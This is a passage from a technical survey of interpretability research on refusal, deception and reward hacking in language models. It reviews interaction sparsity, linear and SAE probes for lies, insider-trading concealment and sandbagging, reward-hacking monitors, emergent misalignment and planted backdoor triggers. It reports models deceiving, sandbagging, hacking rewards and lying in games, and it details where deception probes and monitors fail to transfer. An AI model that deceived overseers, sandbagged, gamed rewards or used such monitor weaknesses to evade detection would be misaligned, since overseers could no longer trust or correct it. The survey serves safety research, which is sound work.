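SPEX assumes that interactions are sparse. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove it. They use Möbius terms, which measure what a group of words adds beyond its smaller subgroups, starting from a fully masked text. Let ū(m) be the average output when m of the n words are visible, minus the output when none are. The theorem has three conditions:

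1. No interaction involves more than M words.
2. ū(m) never falls as m increases, so seeing more of the text raises the model's confidence on average.
3. Confidence doesn't collapse when words are missing. For some constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ × ū(m) whenever m′ is at most m.

With p = 1, for example, a model that sees half of the words must keep at least half of its confidence on average. Under these conditions, the number of order-k interactions with a strength of at least τ is at most roughly proportional to

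n^(p+δ) / (τ|η|)

where δ is a correction term and η is the share of the order-k effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. The number of possible triples grows much faster, roughly as n³. If p + δ is well below 3, a long text can therefore have only a small fraction of its possible triples as strong interactions. The bound becomes weak when nearly everything cancels, because η is then close to zero.

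The theorem's first condition assumes that high-order interactions vanish, so the theorem does not prove it. Ren and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on three language models from 2022 and 2023. They chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences so they could test all 1,024 subsets of those words. High-order interactions were usually close to zero, and p was between about 0.9 and 1.5.

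| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of strong interactions | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |
| Sentences that met the second condition | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Strong interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |

The measured numbers of strong interactions are far below the bound, and they remain fairly small even in sentences that break the second condition. However, "strong" here means at least 5% as large as the strongest interaction in the sentence. Roughly 970 weaker ones remain, and counting them doesn't measure how much of the variation they explain together. Ren and colleagues found that the strength of these interactions usually falls off quickly. The theorem is also less demanding in this test than it sounds, because M was 9, which rules out only the interaction among all ten words.

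### Newer models and the effect of the fitting method

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to newer models, including Qwen3-8B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B. It reports that a prompt typically produces 50 to 150 interactions. The interactions that two models share tend to involve fewer words than the rest, which largely cancel each other out. The study comes from the same research group as the theorem, so it isn't an independent replication. The models tested are also far smaller than the strongest current ones.

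A simple rule can produce a lot of cancellation, so interactions that cancel don't always behave like noise, although Lou and colleagues suggest that they do. The majority of three features a, b and c has the Möbius expansion ab + ac + bc − 2abc. When all three are on, the terms add up to 1 but their absolute values add up to 5, so four fifths of the total strength cancels. A model that took the majority of several pieces of evidence could therefore look noisy by this measure.

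The newer studies also look for sparsity in a more flexible way. An OR of many words requires many Möbius terms (see *Theory: what the order of an interaction means*), so researchers split the output into two parts and explain one with AND terms and the other with OR terms. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), they choose the split that minimizes the total size of all the interactions. The split has one adjustable number for every masked version of the text, so a ten-word text has 1,024 of them. Some of the resulting sparsity therefore comes from the fitting. A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to shuffled outputs and count how many strong interactions remain.

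Noise is a related problem because a Möbius term of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If each output contains independent noise, the variance of the noise in the term is 2ᵏ times that of a single output, or 1,024 times at order ten. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes a further fitting step that removes a small noise term from the outputs. This is reasonable, but it could also remove real but weak high-order interactions. SPEX avoids the amplification because small errors in the outputs stay small in the Fourier expansion.

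Results may also depend on what replaces the hidden words. Kang and colleagues insert a marker for an unknown word, while Lou and colleagues replace the word's vector with one meant to carry no information. Neither produces normal text, so a model's output may change because of the replacements themselves rather than the missing words. That change would look like an interaction among the hidden words. Comparing several replacements on the same prompts would show how large this effect is.

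### Do the conditions hold for refusal?

The theorem's conditions are plausible for predicting the next word of an ordinary sentence, where each additional word usually helps a little, but less so for refusal. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to write the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement depended on both words. In an idealised version, the refusal score is 1 if both words are visible and 0 otherwise. With only one word visible, the average score is 0, but the third condition requires it to be above 0, so the theorem doesn't apply. The score is still very sparse, with just one Möbius term, so the conditions are not necessary for sparsity, although they are sufficient.

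A disguised request could break the second condition. If a fictional frame makes a model less likely to refuse, the refusal score could rise as the harmful words are revealed, then fall as the frame becomes clear. In Ren and colleagues' data, sentences that broke this condition had more interactions, though still a small fraction of the 1,024 possible. The same may or may not be true of refusal.

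Random masking also has a problem with rare combinations. If a behaviour requires ten particular words, a mask that hides each word half the time leaves all ten visible in only one run in 1,024. Nearly all the runs would then produce the same output, and predicting that the behaviour never occurs could give a good fit.

### Synergy and redundancy

Some researchers measure joint effects with information theory instead. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: what only the first gives, what only the second gives, what either gives on its own (redundancy), and what only the two together give (synergy).

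Suppose a and b are independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the target is a XOR b, knowing one bit gives no information about the target and knowing both determines it, so there is 1 bit of synergy and no redundancy. If b is instead a copy of a and the target is a, either bit alone determines the target, so there is 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy.

Most cases are less clear. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that standard information theory provides only three equations for the four unknown parts. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition for one of them. They often define redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide separately. The following table uses that definition and measures information in bits.

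| Target | Revealed by one source | Revealed by both | Redundancy | Synergy | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a XOR b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 2/3 |
| a + b | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |

The last row shows why synergy isn't the same as interaction. The sum of two bits is additive, but it has as much synergy as XOR under this definition. A different definition of redundancy would change the amount, but for a sum of independent bits, synergy always exceeds redundancy by half a bit. There is synergy because someone who knows only a can't tell whether the sum is a or a + 1. High synergy means that several sources are needed to know the target, which can be true even if their effects simply add.

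### The "synergistic core"

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and between experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They gave the models 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to short stories, and recorded the length of each head's output vector for each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next.

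Attention heads in the middle layers had the most synergy relative to redundancy, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. In four models, removing heads in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removing them in random order (repeated five times). The researchers also added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when that quarter was the most synergistic and least when it was the most redundant.

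The clearest numbers come from Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who further trained a small Qwen mathematics model with reinforcement learning, updating only half of its attention heads. Updating the most synergistic half gave results about 1.4 standard deviations better than updating a random half, and about 5 standard deviations better than updating the most redundant half. Each condition had five runs. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

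These experiments suggest that the synergistic heads are important, but not that they interact. Removing them could do a lot of damage simply because each head contributes a lot on its own. Showing an interaction would require comparing the effect of removing the heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The synergistic heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, so some of the damage may come from removing heads in those layers, whether or not they are synergistic. Removing random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

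The researchers' measurements are also only indirectly related to behaviour, because the target in their calculation is the later activity of the same two heads rather than what the model writes. They measure a head's activity by the length of its output vector, which discards the vector's direction, where most of the information about content is. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs of the models in which it measured attention heads.

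Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They treat the synergistic core as an example, but note that the evidence for it is pairwise synergy. Rosas co-wrote both papers. A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources. The results therefore can't support the claim that language models depend on high-order interactions. Riedl and Rosas also describe a test that is sensitive to synergy of any order. It checks whether a summary of the whole system predicts its own future better than the sum of the parts' separate predictions. But overlap between the parts lowers the score, which can be negative even when high-order synergy exists. Models with many backup components would probably have this problem.

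### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have used random masking or information decomposition to measure what share of refusal or deception is additive. Prakash and colleagues come closest, but their factorization machine didn't predict refusal. The additive shares in this section come from film reviews, factual questions and similar tasks, and refusal may not resemble any of them.

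The missing experiment is feasible with current methods. For each prompt, researchers could choose ten SAE features or groups of neurons that affect refusal and test all 1,024 combinations of keeping or removing them. A hundred prompts would take about 100,000 runs, roughly what SPEX needs for three long texts. Testing every combination would avoid the need to assume that interactions are sparse, hierarchical or of low order. The ten chosen components may not include everything that affects refusal, so researchers would also have to report how much refusal remains when all ten are removed.

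A second version could use requests written with and without properties such as a harmful aim, a fictional frame or a stated profession. The model would then see normal text instead of text full of gaps, although some combinations would be hard to write naturally. This version would measure how properties of the prompt combine, while the first would measure how features inside the model combine. If effects were additive in the first version but not in the second, the interactions would probably occur before the layer that the researchers tested.

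Experiments should measure the log-odds of refusing, calculated from the model's probabilities, and also record whether the full response is a refusal. Sampling one response per combination and scoring it as yes or no would add random noise that looks like interaction, so researchers could easily conclude that refusal is more complex than it is. With ten features, only 10 of the 1,023 Fourier terms involve a single feature, so pure noise has an expected additive share of about 1%.

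Measuring interactions in deception requires a case in which the model represents the right answer but gives another. The two-choice questions that Anthropic used with Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a reasonable start, because the model usually still represented the correct answer. The output to measure could be the difference between the two options' scores.

An additive share above 90% on the log-odds scale, on both typical and unusual prompts, would support the view that a few separate features explain refusal. If the share were low but a handful of Möbius terms reproduced nearly all of the variation, refusal would depend on combinations but still have a short description, such as the AND of five features. If the share were low and it took hundreds of terms, different for each prompt, this would be the first direct support from a safety behaviour for the view that these behaviours come from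 complex interactions among many features.

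## Linear probes for deception and reward hacking

Most of the evidence about deception comes from linear probes. A probe adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold. Because this addition is part of the probe, a probe that reliably detects lies does not show that deception itself is additive. As with the refusal direction, the signal the probe reads may come from a complicated combination of features.

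### What researchers label as deception

Some studies of deception label only whether a statement is false, which isn't enough to make it a lie. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, define lying as outputting a false statement when incentivised to, despite "knowing" the truth in a demonstrable sense. One way to test for this knowledge is to ask the model the same question under neutral conditions and check whether it answers correctly. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) points out that "lie" also implies an intention, which such definitions only approximate.

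A model confabulates when it gives a false answer because it doesn't know the fact, so the answer isn't a lie. The search of a small Qwen model described earlier found no feature for confabulation. Strategic deception means misleading someone to achieve a goal, and it doesn't require a false statement. A model that trades on a tip and leaves the tip out of its report has deceived its manager even if every sentence in the report is true.

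A probe trained on true and false sentences may do well on a test of lying only because most lies are false. There is some evidence that models treat lies and factual errors differently. The detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* classifies a model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions, without using its activations. It responded to lies but not to mere factual errors.

### What a probe's score measures

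Most studies report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC measures how well a probe separates deceptive from honest responses, but it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the probe's direction causes. A probe could score 1 by detecting a by-product of deception, much as the small Qwen model's apology feature accompanied refusals but didn't trigger apologies when amplified. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that a direction accounts for 99% of a model's deception, or that the remaining 1% comes from interactions.

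AUROC can also make a monitor look better than it is. A company that screens millions of responses can tolerate only a few false alarms, so it needs to know what share of deceptive responses the probe catches at a low false-positive rate. If the scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe with an AUROC of 0.67 catches about 4% at the same false-positive rate.

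In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using two simple datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest and one with short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

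Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered even these strong results insufficient for a robust defence. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false.

### Do the probes transfer to new kinds of deception?

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used Apollo's datasets with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained only on role-playing scored 0.87 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.71 on the report the model wrote about its trades, and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on the three test sets scored 0.87–0.95, so the information was present but the role-playing probe used the wrong direction for it.

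Yoo and Skapars looked for a better direction by splitting the role-playing activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. They searched the top 100 components and found sets of 8 to 15 on which a probe, still trained only on role-playing, scored 0.93 for the trading report and 0.83 for sandbagging. The search used labels from the test sets, so these scores are an upper limit that a monitor could not reach on an unknown kind of deception.

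The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, presumably because many reflected the style or subject of the role-playing scenarios. When Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model pick the components that seemed most general, without any test data, the score rose to 0.88 for the report but only to 0.66 for sandbagging. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from restricting deception and sycophancy probes to a few directions, here derived from harmful and harmless personas.

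*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a larger drop for small neural-network probes on four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on lies the models told when a system prompt told them to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly. With the most data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on new examples of this kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds.

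The probes transferred worst to a setting in which a potential harm pressures a model into choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. They scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. This setting resembles the study of withheld answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model usually still represented the correct answer. If the open models work similarly, a probe trained on instructed lies may rely on a signal that this behaviour never produces.

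Some of the 0.99 score may not depend on the models' internal activity. Goyal and colleagues also trained probes using only word counts from the question and the reply, and these scored between 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so wording alone evidently helps to identify the lies. Probes that read hidden layers transferred slightly worse on average when trained on more transcripts, perhaps because they adapted more closely to the particular instructions.

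Probes transfer much more easily across topics than across kinds of lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies used the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

### Truth multiplied by polarity

Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", fail on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced this failure to a two-dimensional subspace of activation space. Their explanation shows how an interaction can look like a simple direction.

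Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activity is then roughly

x = baseline + t·d₁ + (t × p)·d₂

The direction d₁ encodes truth in general, and d₂ encodes truth multiplied by polarity. This product is a pairwise interaction (an XOR, up to a change of sign), even though a single direction encodes it.

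Suppose, with invented numbers, that d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and a true affirmative statement moves the activity by 1 along d₁ and 2 along d₂. A probe that compares the averages of true and false affirmative statements will learn the weights 1 and 2.

| Statement | Along d₁ | Along d₂ | Probe's total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | 1 | 2 | 5 | True |
| Paris is the capital of Germany | −1 | −2 | −5 | False |
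| Paris is not the capital of Germany | 1 | −2 | −3 | False (wrong) |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | −1 | 2 | 3 | True (wrong) |

The probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. The training data could not have revealed the problem, because p was always +1, which makes t and t × p identical. If the training set contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the values along d₂ cancel in the averages. The probe then learns the weights 1 and 0 and classifies all four statements correctly.

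Bürger and colleagues built a detector on this idea. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the detector finds one direction for truth and one for polarity, measures the activity along both, and classifies the resulting pair of numbers. A summary of *Truth is universal* on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety research, reports 95% accuracy on lies that a model generated in 52 realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

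Algebraically, either of the two directions could be the interaction. The product t × p has a natural meaning of its own, since it is +1 when the statement would be true without the word "not". A model might first compute whether Berlin matches "capital of Germany", then multiply that by polarity to get the truth of the whole sentence. In that case, the general truth direction d₁ would be the interaction, and d₂ would be one of the features it combines. In a reply on the forum, Bürger accepts that the general direction could be a combination of other features.

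### True statements that count as lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe for any one kind worked well on the others, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks what a dishonest person would say, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

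A probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0 on the second kind, because the labels are reversed. A score of 0.55 suggests that the prompt changes how the model represents truth. Yet when Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets, it did well on every one.

This success is evidence of an interaction. Let c be +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for one that asks for dishonesty, so that a response is honest when t × c is +1. If truth and context each made a separate contribution to the activity, it would be

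x = baseline + t·d₁ + c·d₂

If truth and context contributed separately to the activity, any linear probe's total would rise with t in both datasets or fall with t in both, because c is constant within each dataset. A probe that beat chance on one dataset would then do worse than chance on the other. A linear probe can succeed on both only if the activity contains something that depends on truth and context jointly. The probe could be using some other difference between the datasets' statements, but separate contributions from truth and context can't explain the result.

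Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specific truth directions, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't rule out a general one. Further training seems to rearrange these directions. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Probes can read combinations that seem useless

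In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks tested pairs of features that, unlike truth and negation, have no obvious reason to interact. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not", and trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B. The probes could detect whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice" and containing "not". Other arbitrary pairs gave the same result, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

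Linear probes that can read two properties can't necessarily read their XOR. If the model's activations contain only a direction for each property, a probe can do no better than detect whether at least one is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. Marks also shuffled the model's weights. Probes on the shuffled model could still read both properties, but they couldn't beat this 75% baseline on the XOR. Probes can therefore read the XOR in the original model because of something it learned, not just because it has many dimensions.

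The model may still have no use for it. One commenter suggests that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because both rely on some of the same attention heads. With a and b equal to 1 when a property is present and 0 otherwise, the activity would be

x = baseline + a·d₁ + b·d₂ + ab·e

where e is the small difference. If d₁, d₂ and e are linearly independent, a probe can weight them by 1, 1 and −2 and get a + b − 2ab, which is exactly XOR. On this account, the interaction is a side effect. Another suggestion is that early layers compute many combinations because they can't yet determine which ones later layers will need. In the case of "not", the combination may be directly useful.

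If all such combinations were as prominent as the properties themselves, probes would hardly transfer. A probe trained only on statements by Alice couldn't distinguish truth from the combination of truth and speaker, and would fail on Bob just as Bürger's example fails on statements with "not". Marks's truth probes transferred well from Alice to Bob but less well from affirmative to negated statements. The accidental combinations are probably weaker signals, as the small difference e would suggest.

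A linear probe can read a property even if the model computed it by combining features in a non-additive way. A probe can also detect an AND of two features, a and b, that the model never combined. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the probe can add them and set its threshold at 1.5, so the interaction takes place in the probe.

### Do nonlinear probes do better?

If a layer encoded information about harm through interactions among activations, a probe with interaction terms should beat a linear one. *Beyond Linear Probes* tested this on harmful prompts, but not on deception. Its probe starts with a linear sum and adds products of up to five activations. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

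| Model | Linear probe | Up to fifth-order terms | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The interaction terms added between 0.04 and 1.35 points. For particular categories of harm, accuracy rose by as much as 10% on some models. The improvement came from many combinations of activations that each contributed little. For one clearly harmful prompt that Gemma's probe scored at 18.11, the most influential pairs of activations contributed about 0.005 each.

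Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine to separate harmful from harmless prompts, but these results suggest that a linear probe would have done nearly as well. Goyal and colleagues found something similar for lies, where a probe with 25 times as many parameters improved AUROC by about 0.02 on familiar lies and 0.03 on new ones. The choice of training data seems to limit transfer much more than the probe's form does.

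### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

If SAEs find the features a model uses, a probe on a few of those features should ignore irrelevant details and transfer better than a probe on raw activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets where that intent was disguised in ways absent from the training data.

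The linear probe on raw activations scored above 0.99 even on the new data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. About 20 features together could, but they did worse on the new disguises. The SAE also lost relevant information, since a linear probe on its reconstructions scored about 0.05 lower on new data, or 0.04 after the researchers adapted the SAE to chat text.

Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons for the linear probes' advantage, including that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, or that the SAE may have missed or distorted the concepts that matter. The first would count against the view that a few features explain a safety behaviour, while the second would count only against this SAE. Smith and colleagues can't tell which is right, and they deprioritised basic SAE research partly because of these results. They also cite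 Apollo's work, which found the same advantage for linear probes on deception. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports no consistent gain from SAE probes across many other tasks.

The SAE features also helped the researchers check the data. One of the best features for recognising harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this clue before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Without such a check, a probe could score nearly 1 by detecting punctuation.

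Looking up a feature labelled "deception" is even less reliable. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a party game in which admitting their secret role would probably make them lose. All 38 lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies the researchers examined, although one for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down didn't stop the lying, although the same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

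The most likely problem is the labels. A feature that is active on stories about betrayal may represent the topic and have no role when the model itself lies, a distinction Templeton and colleagues had drawn. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest another explanation, that deception arises from computations distributed over many features. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because they selected features by label and, as far as they report, changed them one by one. They would have missed both a deception feature that wasn't labelled as one and a group of features that works jointly.

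Results were better for insider trading, where the overall pattern of SAE activity separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the features that differed most between the two were about securities regulation, financial transactions, trading code and quantities in structured data, so they could simply reflect whether the response contained a trade.

### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure that training rewards without doing what the measure is meant to track. For example, it might make a program pass its tests without solving the problem. By this definition, a reward hack combines two conditions, a high score and a poor real result.

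*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) therefore looks for the parts separately. It uses one direction for the model's assessment of whether a solution is correct, one for its prediction of whether the solution will earn the reward, and one for reasoning about an exploit. The researchers record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so the probe can't rely on a hack that the model has already written. They also use the same tasks and solutions throughout training so they can follow how each part develops.

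Separate probes for "will earn the reward" and "is incorrect" are better suited than a single hack detector to testing whether hacking comes from separate features or an interaction between them. A single detector could find hacks by adding the two signals and applying a threshold, even if the model never combines them. With separate directions, researchers could change each one alone and then both together, and check whether the combined effect on hacking equals the sum of the individual effects.

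*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests a monitor that detects reward hacking using SAEs, principal components and a classifier. Researchers fine-tuned three small models on mixtures containing between 0% and 100% reward hacks, trained the monitor only on the two extremes, and tested it on the mixtures in between. This is a sensible test of transfer to new models, but because the two extremes share no training data, the monitor may partly learn to recognise which data a model was trained on. Comparing hacks with honest answers from the same mixed model would show whether it detects the hack itself.

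### Reading a signal and correcting the behaviour

In medical triage, a linear probe can detect hazards that a language model often fails to act on. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention. The model identified only 65 of these 144 messages (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98.

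Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does, but this compares a share of hazards with a share of correctly ordered pairs. The probe could also have relied on the source of each message, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that recognised only the source would score about 0.83. The model probably represents more than it acts on, but the gap is hard to quantify from these figures.

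Attempts to correct the misses mostly failed. Adding a direction based on the difference between detected and missed hazards fixed 19 of the 79 misses at the highest strength, but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a much lower strength it fixed 5, while a random direction fixed 7. Amplifying 20 SAE features linked to hazards changed nothing. This is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the researchers trained theirs on only about 63,000 tokens and it was not very sparse, with 1,455 active features per token.

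Truth directions show a similar mismatch. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Most directions specific to one kind of truth raised it slightly, by an average of 0.05. The general direction, which could identify truth across every domain, lowered it slightly, by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the answer.

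A probe can work as a monitor even if its direction has no influence on the model. For example, if it flags a medical message that the model has passed as harmless, a nurse can read the message. But to correct the model from inside, researchers would need to know which later computations use the signal and what else those computations depend on.

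## Audits of models with planted or emergent misbehaviour

Studies like the one on medical triage rarely have an independent record of why a model went wrong. Researchers can create one by planting the fault themselves. They fine-tune a working model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it has a known fault, then look for its cause inside the network. They call the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists use to study disease.

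A model organism allows a stricter test than most, because researchers can compare it with the original model. If they have found the parts responsible for the misbehaviour, removing those parts from the fine-tuned model should lower its rate of misbehaviour to the original's, and adding them to the original should reproduce the misbehaviour. Suppose the original gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the fine-tuned model 41%, and the fine-tuned model with one feature removed 5%. Removing that feature eliminates 36 of the 40 percentage points that fine-tuning added, or 90%.

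If the fault requires two features together, removing either one could eliminate 90% of it. The two percentages would then add up to 180%, so this 90% can't be treated as one feature's share of the fault.

### Emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models trained on incorrect data in many other domains, in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training.

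The OpenAI study traced the behaviour to "misaligned persona" features, which represent kinds of character. Steering with one of them, for a toxic persona, was particularly effective at pushing a model towards or away from misalignment. This feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes provided an early warning before tests of a model's answers found anything wrong.

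*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly replicated this work in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on data such as bad medical advice, then computed the difference in mean activations between the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts. They took as candidates the features that best matched this difference, using an SAE trained on the original model. These included features for villains and for gaslighting.

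In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rate of misbehaviour.

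These results strongly support the view that a few features can control a safety-relevant behaviour, but they don't establish that the behaviour normally comes from only one. Fine-tuning changed several kinds of feature at once, and steering one of them strongly enough could compensate for the others. The 62% is also the highest rate that steering reached, so most combinations of model and feature presumably produced lower rates.

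The search method is also biased towards simple answers. Averaging over many prompts keeps changes that fine-tuning makes on all of them and cancels changes that go in opposite directions on different prompts. In an invented example, fine-tuning moves the activity by 2 along one direction on every prompt, and along a perpendicular direction by +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the rest. The difference between the average activity before and after fine-tuning contains only the first change, which accounts for only 4/13, or 31%, of the average squared change. The change that cancels out could be the one that depends on context.

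Agreement between separately trained models is harder to explain as a by-product of averaging. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found that such models converged on nearly the same direction, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). If each model's misbehaviour came from a different mixture of features, the averages should have differed too. Each model could still have context-dependent changes of its own that the shared direction does not capture.

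A direction taken from a misaligned model might describe the result of fine-tuning without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* addresses this by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and by comparing its interventions with random sets of the same size. To look for the origin of the features that controlled misalignment in pre-training data, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to them, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. On this account, a model learns to represent bad characters from ordinary text, and fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent.

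That would explain how a small change to the model can cause a large change in behaviour. Bad code, bad medical advice and threats have few details in common, but a villain might produce any of them. Working out what a villain would write in each situation is complicated, but the model could already do it, so neither the fine-tuning nor the steering vector had to add that ability.

### Why a trigger is a conjunction

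A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One model organism brings up Israeli food only if the year is 2027. This requires both the right date and a conversation that leaves room for a remark about food. The date is also a combination, of digits and their order, since the same digits in another order should have no effect.

As with any AND, the additive share depends on how often each feature is present. If the trigger occurs on a fraction p of prompts, a suitable topic occurs on a fraction q, and the two are independent, then

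additive share = (p + q − 2pq) / (1 − pq)

The same backdoor can therefore look almost purely interactive or perfectly additive, depending on the test prompts:

| Test prompts | Trigger present | Suitable topic | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| All four combinations equally common | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Suitable topics only | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the topic never varies, so the behaviour follows the trigger exactly and appears to depend on one feature. Researchers who know the trigger often test it this way, comparing the same suitable prompts with and without it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have a sample like the one in the first row, or one with no triggered prompts and so no misbehaviour to explain.

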